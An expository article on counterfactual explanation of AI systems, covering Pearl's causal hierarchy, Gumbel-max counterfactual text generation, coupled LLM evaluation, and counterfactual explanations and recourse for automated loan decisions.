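# Counterfactual Explanation of AI Systems: Why One Outcome Happened and Why a Pattern Persists

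## Two kinds of why-question about a system

A causal explanation of an AI system's behavior compares what the system did with what would have happened under other conditions. People ask for such explanations when a bank's model refuses a loan, an autonomous car crashes, or a language-model agent fails its task. They use "why" for two different questions. A single-case question is whether one outcome that occurred would have been different if a stated thing had been different. A pattern question is which cause produces a recurring result, a difference between groups or a change over time, and how much of it that cause produces. Statisticians, philosophers and lawyers all make this distinction, but in different terms. The mathematics they share shows that a complete answer to a pattern question can leave the single-case question unanswered.

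### A fleet of delivery robots

Suppose a company runs a fleet of delivery robots and wants to replace their navigation software. For each delivery, it chooses the new or old software at random. Of 1,000 deliveries with the new software, 300 fail, compared with 200 of 1,000 with the old.

The pattern question is whether the new software raises the failure rate. The trial shows that it does, from 20% to 30%. With samples of this size, chance would rarely shift the difference by more than about 4 points either way. Because the software was assigned at random, it is the only systematic difference between the two groups of deliveries. If dispatchers had chosen the software themselves and sent the new version mostly to hilly districts, the hills might have caused the extra failures.

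Now take one robot that ran the new software and failed. Did the software cause this failure? In other words, would this delivery, on this street and in this weather, have succeeded with the old software? The old software fails one delivery in five, so the robot might have failed anyway. It helps to sort deliveries by what would happen under each version. There are four sorts, and many mixtures of them fit the trial. Here are two, counted per 1,000 deliveries:

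| Sort of delivery | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Fails only with the new software | 100 | 200 |
| Fails with either | 200 | 100 |
| Fails only with the old software | 0 | 100 |
| Succeeds with either | 700 | 600 |

Both fleets produce 300 failures per 1,000 under the new software and 200 under the old, so no trial of this design, however large, could distinguish them. In fleet A, the new software adds failures and prevents none. In fleet B, it adds some failures and prevents others. Perhaps it gets stuck on gravel that the old software could cross, but climbs kerbs that used to stop the robots. Of the 300 failures under the new software, 100 would have been successes with the old software in fleet A, and 200 in fleet B. The chance that the failed robot would have succeeded with the old software is therefore one third in fleet A and two thirds in fleet B.

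That gap could decide a lawsuit. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note on causal reasoning, describes the civil courts' "but for" test, under which a defendant's action counts as the cause of an injury if, more likely than not, the injury would not have occurred without it. A customer suing over a lost parcel would lose in fleet A and win in fleet B, even though the trial evidence is identical. The trial still limits the probability to a range, which a later section derives.

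### Models, interventions and potential outcomes

Both questions become exact inside a structural causal model, a set of equations that computes each variable from its direct causes and a background factor. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, build it from four ingredients: the background factors U, whose values come from outside the model; the variables V that the model is about; one function for each variable in V; and a probability distribution over U. Each function has the form

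v ← f(pa, u)

where pa stands for the values of the variable's direct causes (its "parents") and u for its background factors. The function is the variable's mechanism. The arrow replaces the usual equals sign because the relation runs one way: changing a parent can change the variable, and changing the variable leaves its parents as they were.

Two equations are enough for the fleet:

X ← U_X
Y ← f(X, U_Y)

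X is 1 for the new software and 0 for the old, and Y is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. U_X is the random draw. U_Y is everything else that makes one delivery differ from another: the route, the weather, the battery, the pedestrians, and any random numbers that the software itself draws. Together, U_X and U_Y determine the outcome, and probabilities are needed only because nobody knows their values for a given delivery. Dawid and Musio (2021) point out in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* that, although U_Y covers so much, the answer to a question of this kind depends only on the pair of outcomes that U_Y yields under the two treatments. There are four possible pairs, so the table needed only four rows.

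An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside. In the model, do(X=x) means striking out the equation for X, writing the constant x in its place, and leaving the other equations as they are. Solving the altered equations for a case with background factors u gives that case's potential outcome, Y_x(u). Every delivery has two potential outcomes, Y₁(u) with the new software and Y₀(u) with the old, and the effect of the new software on that delivery is Y₁(u) − Y₀(u). The average effect is the mean of this difference over the population:

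average effect = E(Y₁) − E(Y₀) = 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10

Since an outcome is either 0 or 1, the effect on any single delivery in the fleet can only be 1, 0 or −1, so it cannot be 0.10.

A counterfactual is what a variable would have been in this very case, with its background factors kept, under an intervention that did not happen. For the failed robot the counterfactual is Y₀, the outcome with the old software, and the single-case question asks for

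P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1)

This is the probability of necessity, the probability that the failure would not have occurred without the new software, given that the robot ran it and failed. The part to the right of the bar describes the delivery that took place, and the part to the left describes the same delivery if the random draw had come out the other way.

We cannot observe the same unit, such as a student or a robot, under two alternative conditions at once. The statistician Paul Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. If a fourth grader spends the year on a novel arithmetic programme, we cannot see the score the child would have earned in June on the standard one. Holland describes two ways around the problem. The "scientific solution" is to assume that the unit stays the same between trials, or that two units are alike.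 People make this assumption, usually safely, when they flick a switch and conclude that it turned on the light. An engineer also makes it when sending the failed robot over the same route again with the old software, but a wet pavement or a different crowd can make the assumption false.

The "statistical solution" estimates an average effect instead of the effect on an individual unit. One group of units supplies the mean of Y₁, another supplies the mean of Y₀, and random assignment makes the two means comparable. Holland warns that if effects vary widely across units, the average may be irrelevant to a particular unit, "no matter how carefully we estimate it".

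Even the average depends on conditions. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) list two in *Causal Inference*, a comparison of the main formal frameworks: one unit's treatment must not affect another unit's outcome, and the treatment must not come in several versions. Robots that block each other on a narrow pavement would violate the first condition, and a patch to the new software halfway through the trial would violate the second.

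### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged causal questions on three levels by the activity each requires, which is seeing, doing or imagining. Seeing covers associations, P(y | x), such as how often robots with the new software fail. Doing covers interventions, P(y | do(x)), such as how often robots would fail if the company put the new software on all of them. Imagining covers counterfactuals, P(y_x | x′, y′), such as whether a particular robot that failed with the new software would also have failed with the old.

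A drug example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows how much the three answers can differ within a single model. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the rest, and doctors prescribe it mostly to patients with high blood pressure, all of whom happen to be resistant. At the level of seeing, the drug looks beneficial, since 74% of the patients who take it survive, against 32% of those who do not. At the level of doing, it looks harmful, since 25% of patients would survive if everyone took it and 40% would if no one did. The two results differ because the doctors gave the drug to people who were likely to survive anyway. At the level of imagining, only about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived had they taken the drug, and about 89% of the untreated patients who survived would have died with it. So the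 doctors had chosen well, although the drug does harm on average. Neither the survival rates by treatment nor a trial would have been enough to establish this.

Someone with the full set of equations can compute all three kinds of answer, but most investigators have only data. Bareinboim and colleagues prove the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which states that for almost every structural causal model, data from a lower level do not determine the answers at a higher level. Some other model matches the original on everything at the lower level but differs at the higher one. Here "almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being an exception.

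The step from doing to imagining is harder to accept because randomised trials are so well regarded. Wang and colleagues repeat an example that illustrates it. Someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly. You call heads, the coin comes up tails, and you lose. Heads and tails are equally likely to win, so the average effect of calling one instead of the other is zero. But on this flip, calling tails would have won you $10,000.

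Bareinboim and colleagues apply the same structure to a clinic. A coin flip decides who gets a treatment, and half of the patients in each group recover. In one version of the clinic, the treatment is inert. In the other, the treatment has to match a hidden trait, as the call had to match the coin. The half of the population with the trait recover if treated and die if not, and the other half die if treated and recover if not. A randomised trial finds an average effect of zero in both clinics. But a patient who took the treatment and died would have died anyway in the first clinic, and would certainly have lived without the treatment in the second. The trial cannot tell these cases apart because it shows only one of each patient's two potential outcomes.

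Such questions can still be answered, but the theorem means that the answer requires something besides the data, usually an assumption about the mechanisms. Engineers who knew that the new software never rescues a delivery could rule out fleet B. In exceptional systems, a trial is enough. If Y simply copies X, for instance, the outcomes under each intervention determine every counterfactual. People who study software often have an advantage over people who study patients, because they may have the equations themselves, as code they can rerun on the same inputs.

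### Older names for the distinction

The distinction between the two questions is much older than the equations. Dawid and Musio trace it to John Stuart Mill's work of 1843 and call its two sides "effects of causes" and "causes of effects". Studying the effects of causes means asking what an intervention tends to bring about, while studying the causes of effects means asking whether an earlier exposure was responsible for a given outcome. Holland urged statisticians to concentrate on the effects of causes, arguing that statistics is good at measurement.

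Courts need answers to both kinds of question. In 2014 more than three thousand women sued Pfizer, claiming that its drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. As Dawid and Musio recount, the plaintiffs had to establish general causation (can Lipitor cause diabetes?) and then specific causation (did it cause diabetes in these women?). The court held that they had not established general causation for the three lower doses, left the question open for the 80 mg dose, and found specific causation unproven in the two test cases.

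Dawid and Musio's treatment of one plaintiff, Juanita, suggests that a single-case question is one about an outcome that has already happened. Legal scholars describe the distinction as one between groups and individuals, but a question about one person can also be a question about the future. Before she takes Lipitor, Juanita may ask whether she should. She can answer with two forecasts from data on people like her, one for taking the drug and one for not taking it. After three years on the drug and a diagnosis of diabetes, she asks whether the drug was to blame. There is no event left to forecast, because she already knows that she took Lipitor and that she has diabetes. She doesn't know how the two are connected.

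Philosophers distinguish token (or singular) causation, as in "The drought caused the famine", from type (or general) causation, as in "Drowsy driving causes crashes" (both examples are from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation*, 2022). According to the encyclopedia's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, counterfactual analyses from the 1970s until the start of this century dealt only with token causation, that is, with claims that one event caused another.

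Data scientists use the word "counterfactual" in two ways. In *From What Ifs to Insights*, Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025) treat a counterfactual as an if-then statement whose "if" part is untrue. Researchers in causal inference choose the "if" and estimate the "then", generally as an average over a group. For example, they might ask whether race affects the probability of being invited to a job interview. Researchers in explainable AI start with the "then" and search for an "if" that fits one person, such as "if your résumé had mentioned Python, the model would have predicted an invitation." This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a small change to a model's input that would have changed its output. Because it concerns the model's prediction, it may be true even if learning Python would not improve the applicant's work.

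### Dividing a failure between two faults

So far one cause has been under suspicion at a time. Often there are several, and then someone will want to know how much each contributed, whether to one failure or to a failure rate. A common way to divide a total among contributors is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of games, where the total is a payoff that several players earn together. Add the contributors one by one in some order and note how much the total rises as each comes in. Do the same for every possible order. A contributor's Shapley value is the average of what it added. In symbols, with v(S) for the total that a set S of contributors produces,

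share of i = average over all orders of [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where S contains the contributors that come before i in the order.

Suppose a robot fails only when two faults occur together, a dirty camera and an outdated map. Count failure as 1 and no failure as 0. Whichever fault is introduced first adds 0, and the second adds 1. Averaged over the two possible orders, each fault gets a share of one half. These shares are Shapley values, which always sum to the total, here 1. Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, use this averaging to divide the explanation of a single event among the variables that led to it.

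However, two faults can get equal shares under different causal structures. Suppose either fault alone would have stopped the robot. Whichever is added first now contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so each again gets one half. But cleaning the camera would have prevented the failure only if both faults were needed to cause it.

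## Computing what would have happened in one case

Anyone who has the robot's structural causal model can calculate whether cleaning the camera would have prevented the failure. Pearl's method has three steps, which he called abduction, action and prediction:

1. Infer the background factors from what happened.
2. Intervene on the variable in question.
3. Solve the altered equations with the background factors from step 1.

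### A car that stopped too late

Suppose a car's stopping distance D, in metres, depends on its speed V, in metres per second:

D ← 1.5V + U

U stands for everything else that affects the stopping distance, such as the road surface, the tyres and the driver's reactions, and it averages 0 over all cars. One car brakes at V = 10, hits a traffic cone 11 metres ahead and stops after 18 metres. Would it have stopped before the cone if V had been 6?

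At V = 10 the average car needs 15 metres, so this car's U is 18 − 15 = 3. Perhaps the road was wet. Setting V to 6 and keeping U at 3 gives

D₆ = 1.5 × 6 + 3 = 12

so this car would have hit the cone anyway. The average car needs only 9 metres at that speed and would have stopped in time.

In *Methods for Causal Inference*, a lecture course at the University of Edinburgh, Khamseh gives an everyday example of why the outcome itself is evidence. You go to a bar, wait 40 minutes for a drink and wish you had gone to a different one. The usual wait at the other bar is a poor estimate of how long you would have waited there, because your 40-minute wait suggests that the whole town is busy tonight.

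The answer also depends on the form of the equation. Suppose a wet road multiplies the stopping distance instead of adding to it, so that D ← 1.5V × W, where W averages 1. The average distance at each speed stays the same, but W for this car is 18/15 = 1.2, so at V = 6 it would have needed 10.8 metres and stopped just short of the cone. Brake tests on many cars could show which equation is right, because stopping distances vary equally at every speed if U adds to the distance, but vary more at high speeds if W multiplies it.

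In both versions, one observation determines the background factor exactly. More often, several values fit the observation, and step 1 gives a probability for each. This is why the answer for the failed delivery robot was a probability even within a known fleet.

### Keeping the luck the same

The randomness in a language model's output is a background factor that its developers added deliberately. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, a neural network computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and a sampler picks one at random according to those probabilities.

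Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that names blue as its favourite colour and adds that blue is the colour of the sea. Replacing "blue" with "purple" and letting the model continue does not show what it would have written in that case, because the sampler makes new draws. The continuation may differ because of the new word or because of the new draws. Restarting the random number generator from the same seed does not help, because the model now starts partway through its answer and uses each draw for a different token.

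To keep the draws fixed, one needs an equation that turns draws into a choice. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, took one from an old sampling trick. Each option gets a score, which is the logarithm of its probability, plus a random draw of its own. The highest total wins:

chosen option = the option t with the largest log p(t) + g(t)

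The draws g(t) come from the Gumbel distribution. A computer can produce one by taking a random number r between 0 and 1 and calculating −log(−log r). These draws make each option win with exactly its assigned probability.

Suppose a model is choosing between the tokens "tea" and "coffee", and the draws are 0.20 for tea and 0.50 for coffee. In the table, these draws stay fixed while the probabilities vary.

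| Probabilities (tea, coffee) | Total for tea | Total for coffee | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4 | −0.51 + 0.20 = −0.31 | −0.92 + 0.50 = −0.42 | tea |
| 0.7, 0.3 | −0.36 + 0.20 = −0.16 | −1.20 + 0.50 = −0.70 | tea |
| 0.5, 0.5 | −0.69 + 0.20 = −0.49 | −0.69 + 0.50 = −0.19 | coffee |

Reusing the draws is easy for someone who planned ahead. Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at every token, which takes only a few integers, and regenerate the draws when they need them. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, infer the draws behind a text that already exists. They need the model that wrote it, and for each position in the text they do the following:

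1. Pick a winning total at random for the token that appeared.
2. Pick a total for every other token, using only the part of its distribution below the winning total.
3. Subtract each token's score from its total, which leaves its draw.

They then give these draws to the changed model, which chooses its tokens by the same highest-total rule. If the new text is longer than the old one, the extra tokens need fresh draws.

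Many sets of random draws could have produced the same text, so each run of the procedure gives one of many possible counterfactual texts. Suppose we know only that the model wrote "tea" when the probability of "tea" was 0.6 and that of the alternative was 0.4. On average, 60 of every 100 draws produce "tea" at those odds, and 50 of those 60 would also produce it at even odds. The chance that the model would still have written "tea" at even odds is therefore five sixths.

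### Same behaviour, opposite counterfactuals

That five sixths depends on the sampling rule, and no experiment on the model's outputs can test the rule. Take a model that answers yes half the time under prompt A and half the time under prompt B. It received prompt A and answered yes. What would it have answered under prompt B? Let r be the random number between 0 and 1 that decides the answer, and compare two possible rules:

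| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Matching rule | yes if r is below 0.5 | yes if r is below 0.5 |
| Opposing rule | yes if r is below 0.5 | yes if r is 0.5 or more |

The model would have answered yes again under the matching rule and no under the opposing rule. Both rules produce half yes and half no answers under each prompt, so trials cannot distinguish them, just as trials could not distinguish the two clinics.

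Someone with access to the software can look up the rule. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) points out that PyTorch, a library on which many language models run, uses a Gumbel-max sampler by default. But the developers could replace it with another correct sampler without any user noticing, and the answer about prompt B could change.

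With more than two options, some rules give strange answers. In an example of Oberst and Sontag's, an action leads to one of four outcomes, and a different action would have changed their probabilities:

| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action taken | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Other action | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

One common sampler lays the outcomes end to end on a line from 0 to 1, gives each a length equal to its probability, and picks the one on which a random number falls. Outcome 2 occurred, so the number was between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the other action, the same number would have given outcome 3 if the outcomes were ordered 1, 2, 3, 4, but outcome 4 if they were ordered 1, 2, 4, 3. The choice of order is arbitrary. It is also hard to see why the outcome would have changed from 2 to 3, since the other action makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves outcome 2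 as likely as before.

Oberst and Sontag exclude such answers with a condition they call counterfactual stability. Suppose outcome i occurred, and write p for the probabilities as they were and p′ for the probabilities after the change. Then outcome j could have occurred instead only if

p′(j)/p(j) > p′(i)/p(i)

In other words, the change must favour j more than i. In the example, this ratio is 1 for outcome 2, about 0.83 for outcome 3 and 2.5 for outcome 4, so only outcome 4 could have replaced outcome 2. Gumbel-max sampling always satisfies the condition because the draws stay fixed, so another outcome can replace the original only if its score rises relative to the original's. In the example, it gives a 77% chance that outcome 2 would still have occurred and a 23% chance of outcome 4. For the yes-or-no model, it agrees with the matching rule.

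Whether to accept the condition depends on the system. With two options, the condition implies monotonicity, the assumption that a change that makes an outcome more likely overall never prevents it in an individual case. Fleet A fits this assumption, but fleet B's kerb-climbing software violates it. A language model's sampler has nothing like the kerbs because its draws are just random numbers, and whoever runs an evaluation can choose the sampler.

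Ravfogel and colleagues also argue from the psychology of choice. In 1927 Louis Thurstone modelled a decision by giving each option a fixed value plus a random fluctuation, with the highest total determining the choice. If a language model chooses among more than two tokens in this way, with independent fluctuations from a single distribution, only Gumbel draws reproduce its probabilities. Ravfogel and colleagues present this mainly as an appeal to precedent, and they acknowledge that other samplers also satisfy counterfactual stability and may give different counterfactuals. Chatzi and colleagues cite another objection by Martin Haugh and Raghav Singal, who found cases in which counterfactual stability allows counterfactuals that it was supposed to exclude.

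Even with an agreed sampling rule, the rest of the model can be wrong. Oberst and Sontag demonstrated this with simulated sepsis patients. They recorded 1,000 courses of treatment under a good policy, hid the patients' glucose levels and diabetes, fitted a model to the remaining data, and derived a new policy from it. The new policy was much worse than the old one, but standard estimates of its performance were higher, and the average over the counterfactuals overestimated its performance just as much.

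The individual cases were more useful. About a tenth of the patients had died but, according to the computation, would probably have lived under the new policy. A doctor could check each of these predictions against the patient's chart. In one case, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The fitted model predicted a quick discharge because it had no glucose variable.

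### What a small change does to a text

With the same prompt and the same random draws, an unchanged language model reproduces its text exactly. Any difference after a change is therefore an effect of that change, given the sampling rule. Ravfogel and colleagues used this to look for side effects of three ways of modifying a model. They used MEMIT, which rewrites a particular fact in a model's weights, to change the Louvre's location to Rome and the koalas' habitat to New Zealand. They used steering, which shifts a model's internal activity, to push the text towards honesty or from male to female subjects. The third method was instruction tuning, which trains a model further on examples of following instructions.

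The researchers took the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences and let the original model continue each for up to 25 tokens. They then inferred the random draws behind each continuation and had the modified model write its own version using the same draws. Few of the sentences were about museums or koalas, the subjects of the edits, so a precise edit should have left nearly all of them unchanged. MEMIT came closest, with versions that differed from the originals by 10–15% in edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. With instruction tuning, a sentence about an Egyptian weightlifter became one about a squash player.

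The edits also often failed to change the fact they targeted. Among 75 texts that had placed the Louvre in Paris, 54.6% of the new versions placed it in Rome and 45.4% still placed it in Paris. Other details changed too. For example, a text in which the Louvre dated from 1308 in Paris became one in which Pope Hadrian established it in Rome in 1108. These fact-editing results come only from GPT2-XL, a small, early model, because the researchers could not get the edits to work on the newer LLaMA3-8b. Edit distance is also a crude measure of harm, because one changed token alters the context for every later token, and a harmless rewording can count for as much as a new falsehood.

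Chatzi and colleagues changed words in the text but not the model. Llama 3 8B had written a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a golden island, reaches for its treasure and loses everything. They renamed the captain Maeve in the opening sentence and reused the same random draws. The next sentence was the same, but then Maeve wished for her lost love and got him back. With fresh draws, the story departed from the original within a few words. Deleting the word "trusty" from the description of the ship changed only the last few words of the story.

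In a larger test, with 4,000 altered texts from each of two models, continuations that reused the draws again stayed closer to the originals than continuations with fresh draws. On Llama 3 8B, the researchers repeated the test with the end-to-end sampler, which does not guarantee counterfactual stability. Reusing the draws still kept the texts closer to the originals than fresh draws did, though less so than with Gumbel-max.

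The same technique can reveal a bias that doesn't appear in group figures. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B generate fictional census records, 114 of them usable, in which men and women had the same median income. The researchers then changed each person's sex and regenerated the record with the same random draws. Income stayed the same or fell for most of the original men, and stayed the same or rose for most of the original women. With another model, Ministral 8B, changing Asian American people to Black or African American shifted their occupations from science and engineering towards the humanities.

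### Two models, one set of draws

Corvelo Benz and colleagues kept the prompt and the random draws the same and replaced the whole model. Two identical copies of a model would always give the same answer under this method. If each copy had its own draws, one would correctly answer some questions that the other got wrong, and it could take many samples to show that they were equally good.

On a benchmark with right and wrong answers, the expected difference in accuracy is the same with shared draws as with separate ones, but the variance is not:

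variance with separate draws = variance with shared draws + 2 × covariance

If the two models tend to succeed together when they have the same prompt and the same draws, the covariance is positive and sharing the draws makes the estimate more precise. On college computer science questions, a comparison of Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters needed 40% fewer samples for the same error. The reduction reached 75% for more closely related models and was essentially zero for very different ones.

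When a judge compares two answers and counts wins, sharing the draws can change the result itself. Suppose a question has a better and a worse answer, and two models give the better one 50% and 60% of the time. With separate draws, the weaker model wins 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the comparisons and the stronger one 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%. With shared draws and a sampler that satisfies counterfactual stability, the weaker model never wins, because the stronger one gives the better answer whenever the weaker one does. The stronger model wins 10%, and the rest are ties. The gap is 10 points either way, but with three models the ranking can change, as in this example from Corvelo Benz and colleagues:

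| Model | Better answer, question 1 | Better answer, question 2 | Average win rate, separate draws | Average win rate, shared draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 100% | 15.5% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 48% | 90% | 15.7% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 50% | 89% | 16.2% | 3.0% |

Across the two questions, Model 1 gives the better answer most often, 70% of the time. It ranks last with separate draws and first with shared ones.

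The researchers saw a milder version of this in practice when GPT-4o judged the answers of six Llama models to 500 questions. With separate draws, an 8-billion-parameter model and a compressed copy of it tied for first place. With shared draws, the original ranked first alone. Pairing the draws cannot change a difference in accuracy, because that difference is an average effect. But a win rate with shared draws depends on what two models would do given the same draws, and therefore on the untestable choice of sampling rule.

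### Meanings instead of tokens

Keeping the draws for each token can give absurd answers when a token's meaning changes. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, imagine an agent in a text adventure that meets a bear in the woods and chooses option 2, which is to hide. In the counterfactual, the agent meets a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the lion. The choice of "2" in the woods is evidence of a high draw for the token "2", so a token-level method makes that token more likely in the jungle too, even though hiding was cautious and facing the lion is reckless. If the jungle offers an option that the woods did not, there is no draw for it.

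Pona and colleagues add a variable for what an action means in its situation, which in this example is either cautious or courageous. They infer the background factors only from the meaning of the agent's action, which was cautious. They then compute how likely each meaning would be in the new situation and weight the available actions by how well they fit those meanings. In the jungle, options 1 and 3 are both cautious, so both become more likely. The method needs only samples of the model's output, but many of them.

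To test it, they repeated the steering from male to female subjects on 250 short biographies. Their method changed the most likely profession in 4% of cases, compared with 40% for the token-level method. In another test, they replaced the last token of a prompt taken from a Reddit comment and classified the emotion of the continuation. With GPT2-XL, the emotion changed in 2% of cases, compared with 32%. The advantage was smaller when another language model chose the categories, with rates of 27% and 54%.

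Much of this advantage is built in, because the method uses the original profession or emotion as evidence and favours texts that match it. Averaged over the background factors, both methods produce each output as often as the changed model does, so experiments on outputs cannot show which method is right about a single case. The choice of method depends on what the questioner wants to hold fixed. A method that holds professions steady is unsuitable for checking whether steering alters people's professions. The choice of categories also matters. If the only categories are cautious and courageous, hiding from the bear and running away from it count as the same action.

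## Counterfactual explanations of a single prediction

A counterfactual explanation identifies an input that would have produced the outcome someone wanted. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed such explanations for automated decisions about people. In the paper's example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused a loan because the applicant's income was £30,000, and that £45,000 would have been enough.

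Anyone with access to the model can check this by entering £45,000 and running it again. If the model has no random element, nothing else differs between the two runs, so the fundamental problem of causal inference does not arise. The rerun shows what the model would have done with a different number in the income field. But as *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) points out, it does not necessarily reveal anything about causes outside the computer. An applicant who really earned £15,000 more might also have a different job, different debts and a different address.

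### Searching for the smallest change

Training a model means adjusting its weights until its outputs fit the data. Wachter and colleagues hold the weights fixed and adjust the input instead. Write f for the model, x for the original input and y′ for the output the person wanted. The search looks for the input x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is the penalty for missing the wanted output, and the second is the distance from the original input. λ is the weight on the first term. If λ is small, the search ends before the output reaches the target, so one raises λ and searches again until the output is close enough.

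Suppose a bank approves a loan if income minus twice debt is at least 20, with all amounts in thousands. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10 scores 10 and is refused. The distance is the sum of the absolute changes in income and debt. Taking 1 off the debt raises the score by 2, while adding 1 to the income raises it by 1, so the search changes only the debt. With λ = 0.1, it stops at a debt of 6.25 and a score of 17.5. With λ = 1, it stops at 5.125 and 19.75. As λ grows further, the debt approaches 5, which gives the required score of 20.

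An income of 40 would also be enough, and so would many combinations of a higher income and a lower debt. The distance determines which of them counts as closest:

| Distance | Closest successful application |
|---|---|
| Sum of absolute changes | Income 30, debt 5 |
| Sum of squared changes | Income 32, debt 6 |
| Sum of absolute changes, each divided by the variable's spread (here 12 for income and 3 for debt) | Income 40, debt 10 |

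Wachter and colleagues suggest the third distance as a first choice. They measure a variable's spread by its median absolute deviation, the median distance of people's values from the median value. Dividing each change by this deviation makes the change count for less if people differ widely on that variable. Using absolute changes also tends to leave most variables unchanged, whereas using squared changes favours many small adjustments, which are harder to explain.

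They compared distances on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam (LSAT) score. For each of five students, they searched for input values that would have produced an average prediction. Under the plain squared distance, the search gave race meaningless values such as 0.3. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search returned grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4, because the grade average has a much smaller range than the exam score and large changes to it added little to the distance. With the recommended distance, the grade averages did not change. For example, one student would have had an average prediction with an LSAT score of 34.

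For the two Black students, the explanations changed their race to white and raised their exam scores, which is evidence that the model's predictions for them depended on race. The explanations for the three white students did not include race, although they came from the same model. So an explanation that leaves out race is no evidence that the model ignores it.

An input can be close to the original and still be impossible. The same kind of search produces adversarial examples, which are images changed so slightly that people barely notice, but enough that a classifier labels them differently. These images seem to lie just outside the range of real photographs. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that an explanation must describe a case that is possible as well as close.

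### From a changed input to an action

"Income 40" is true of the bank's model, but it may be poor advice. Suppose the applicant puts part of any extra income towards the debt, so that each extra 1 of income cuts the debt by 0.25:

Debt ← U − 0.25 × Income

The three-step computation from the previous section gives U = 10 + 7.5 = 17.5 for this applicant. If income rises by r, debt falls to 10 − 0.25r and the score becomes

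(30 + r) − 2(10 − 0.25r) = 10 + 1.5r

A rise of about 6.7 is therefore enough, which is a third less than the explanation suggested. The advice can also err in the other direction. A better-paid job might require a car bought on credit, so that debt rises with income:

| Effect of each extra 1 of income on debt | Rise in income needed |
|---|---|
| −0.25 | 6.7 |
| 0 | 10 |
| +0.25 | 20 |
| +0.5 | No rise is enough |

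In the third row, an applicant who followed the advice and reached an income of 40 would have a debt of 12.5 and a score of 15. The bank would refuse again, even though the explanation was correct about the model.

Amir-Hossein Karimi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera made this argument in *Algorithmic Recourse* (2021). Recourse means something a person can do to get a better decision. They replace the search for the nearest input with a search for the cheapest action:

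minimise cost(a), subject to f(x_a) = approval

Here a is a set of interventions, such as raising income by 6.7, and x_a is what this person's data would be after those interventions, with the person's background factors held fixed. Paying off 5 of the debt is also an action, and it works in every row of the table because the equation makes debt depend on income, so paying off debt leaves income unchanged.

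This approach requires someone to supply the equations. Wachter and colleagues left them out on purpose, arguing that an accurate causal model of, say, age, body mass index and number of pregnancies is extremely hard to build and to explain. They also wanted people to be able to check the data behind a decision, which does not require a causal model because a clerical error in one field does not alter the others. If the applicant's debt was really 5 and the bank had recorded 10, changing that one number and rerunning the model is the right test. Someone planning what to do next year needs the causal model, and also needs the bank to keep using the same rule.

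### Why importance scores answer a different question

A more common way to explain a prediction is to give each feature an importance score. SHAP, a widely used method, does this with Shapley values, which divide the difference between a person's prediction and the average prediction among the features. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 38 and a debt of 5, and therefore a score of 28. Our applicant scores 18 points lower. Income accounts for 8 of those points and debt for 10.

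These figures do not depend on where the bank draws the line, but the decision does. The table shows what would happen if the applicant had the average value for one feature or for both, under three possible thresholds:

| Score needed | Average income (score 18) | Average debt (score 20) | Both (score 28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Approved | Approved | Approved |
| 20 | Refused | Approved | Approved |
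| 25 | Refused | Refused | Approved |

At a threshold of 20, income has a large importance score, but an average income would not have changed the decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues raise this as the first of two objections to using importance scores to explain decisions. A score explains the model's prediction, but a company's decision may also depend on other things. For example, a lender might accept a risky borrower at a high interest rate.

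Their second objection applies even to scores calculated for the decision itself. As with the robot's dirty camera and outdated map, the applicant can't tell from equal Shapley values whether either change alone is enough, as in the top row, or both are needed, as in the bottom row.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues define an explanation as a set of inputs that changes the decision when all of them change, but not when only some of them do. To limit the possible changes, they ask what the system would have decided without the evidence that an input provides. If a bank's system flags a card payment made abroad, one can replace the location with the cardholder's home country and see whether the flag disappears. Removing the evidence that the payment went to a casino might also clear the flag, so this method can also produce several explanations for one decision. It therefore includes a search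 procedure that sorts them by their relevance in the context, for example by how easy they are to communicate.

Feature attribution and counterfactual explanation can complement each other. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2021), Ramaravind Mothilal, Divyat Mahajan and colleagues generated many counterfactual explanations for each prediction and scored each feature by how often it changed across them. On three standard datasets about income and credit, these scores often differed from those of two attribution methods, SHAP and LIME. The features that SHAP and LIME ranked highest were often neither necessary nor sufficient for changing the prediction.

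### Five types of explanation

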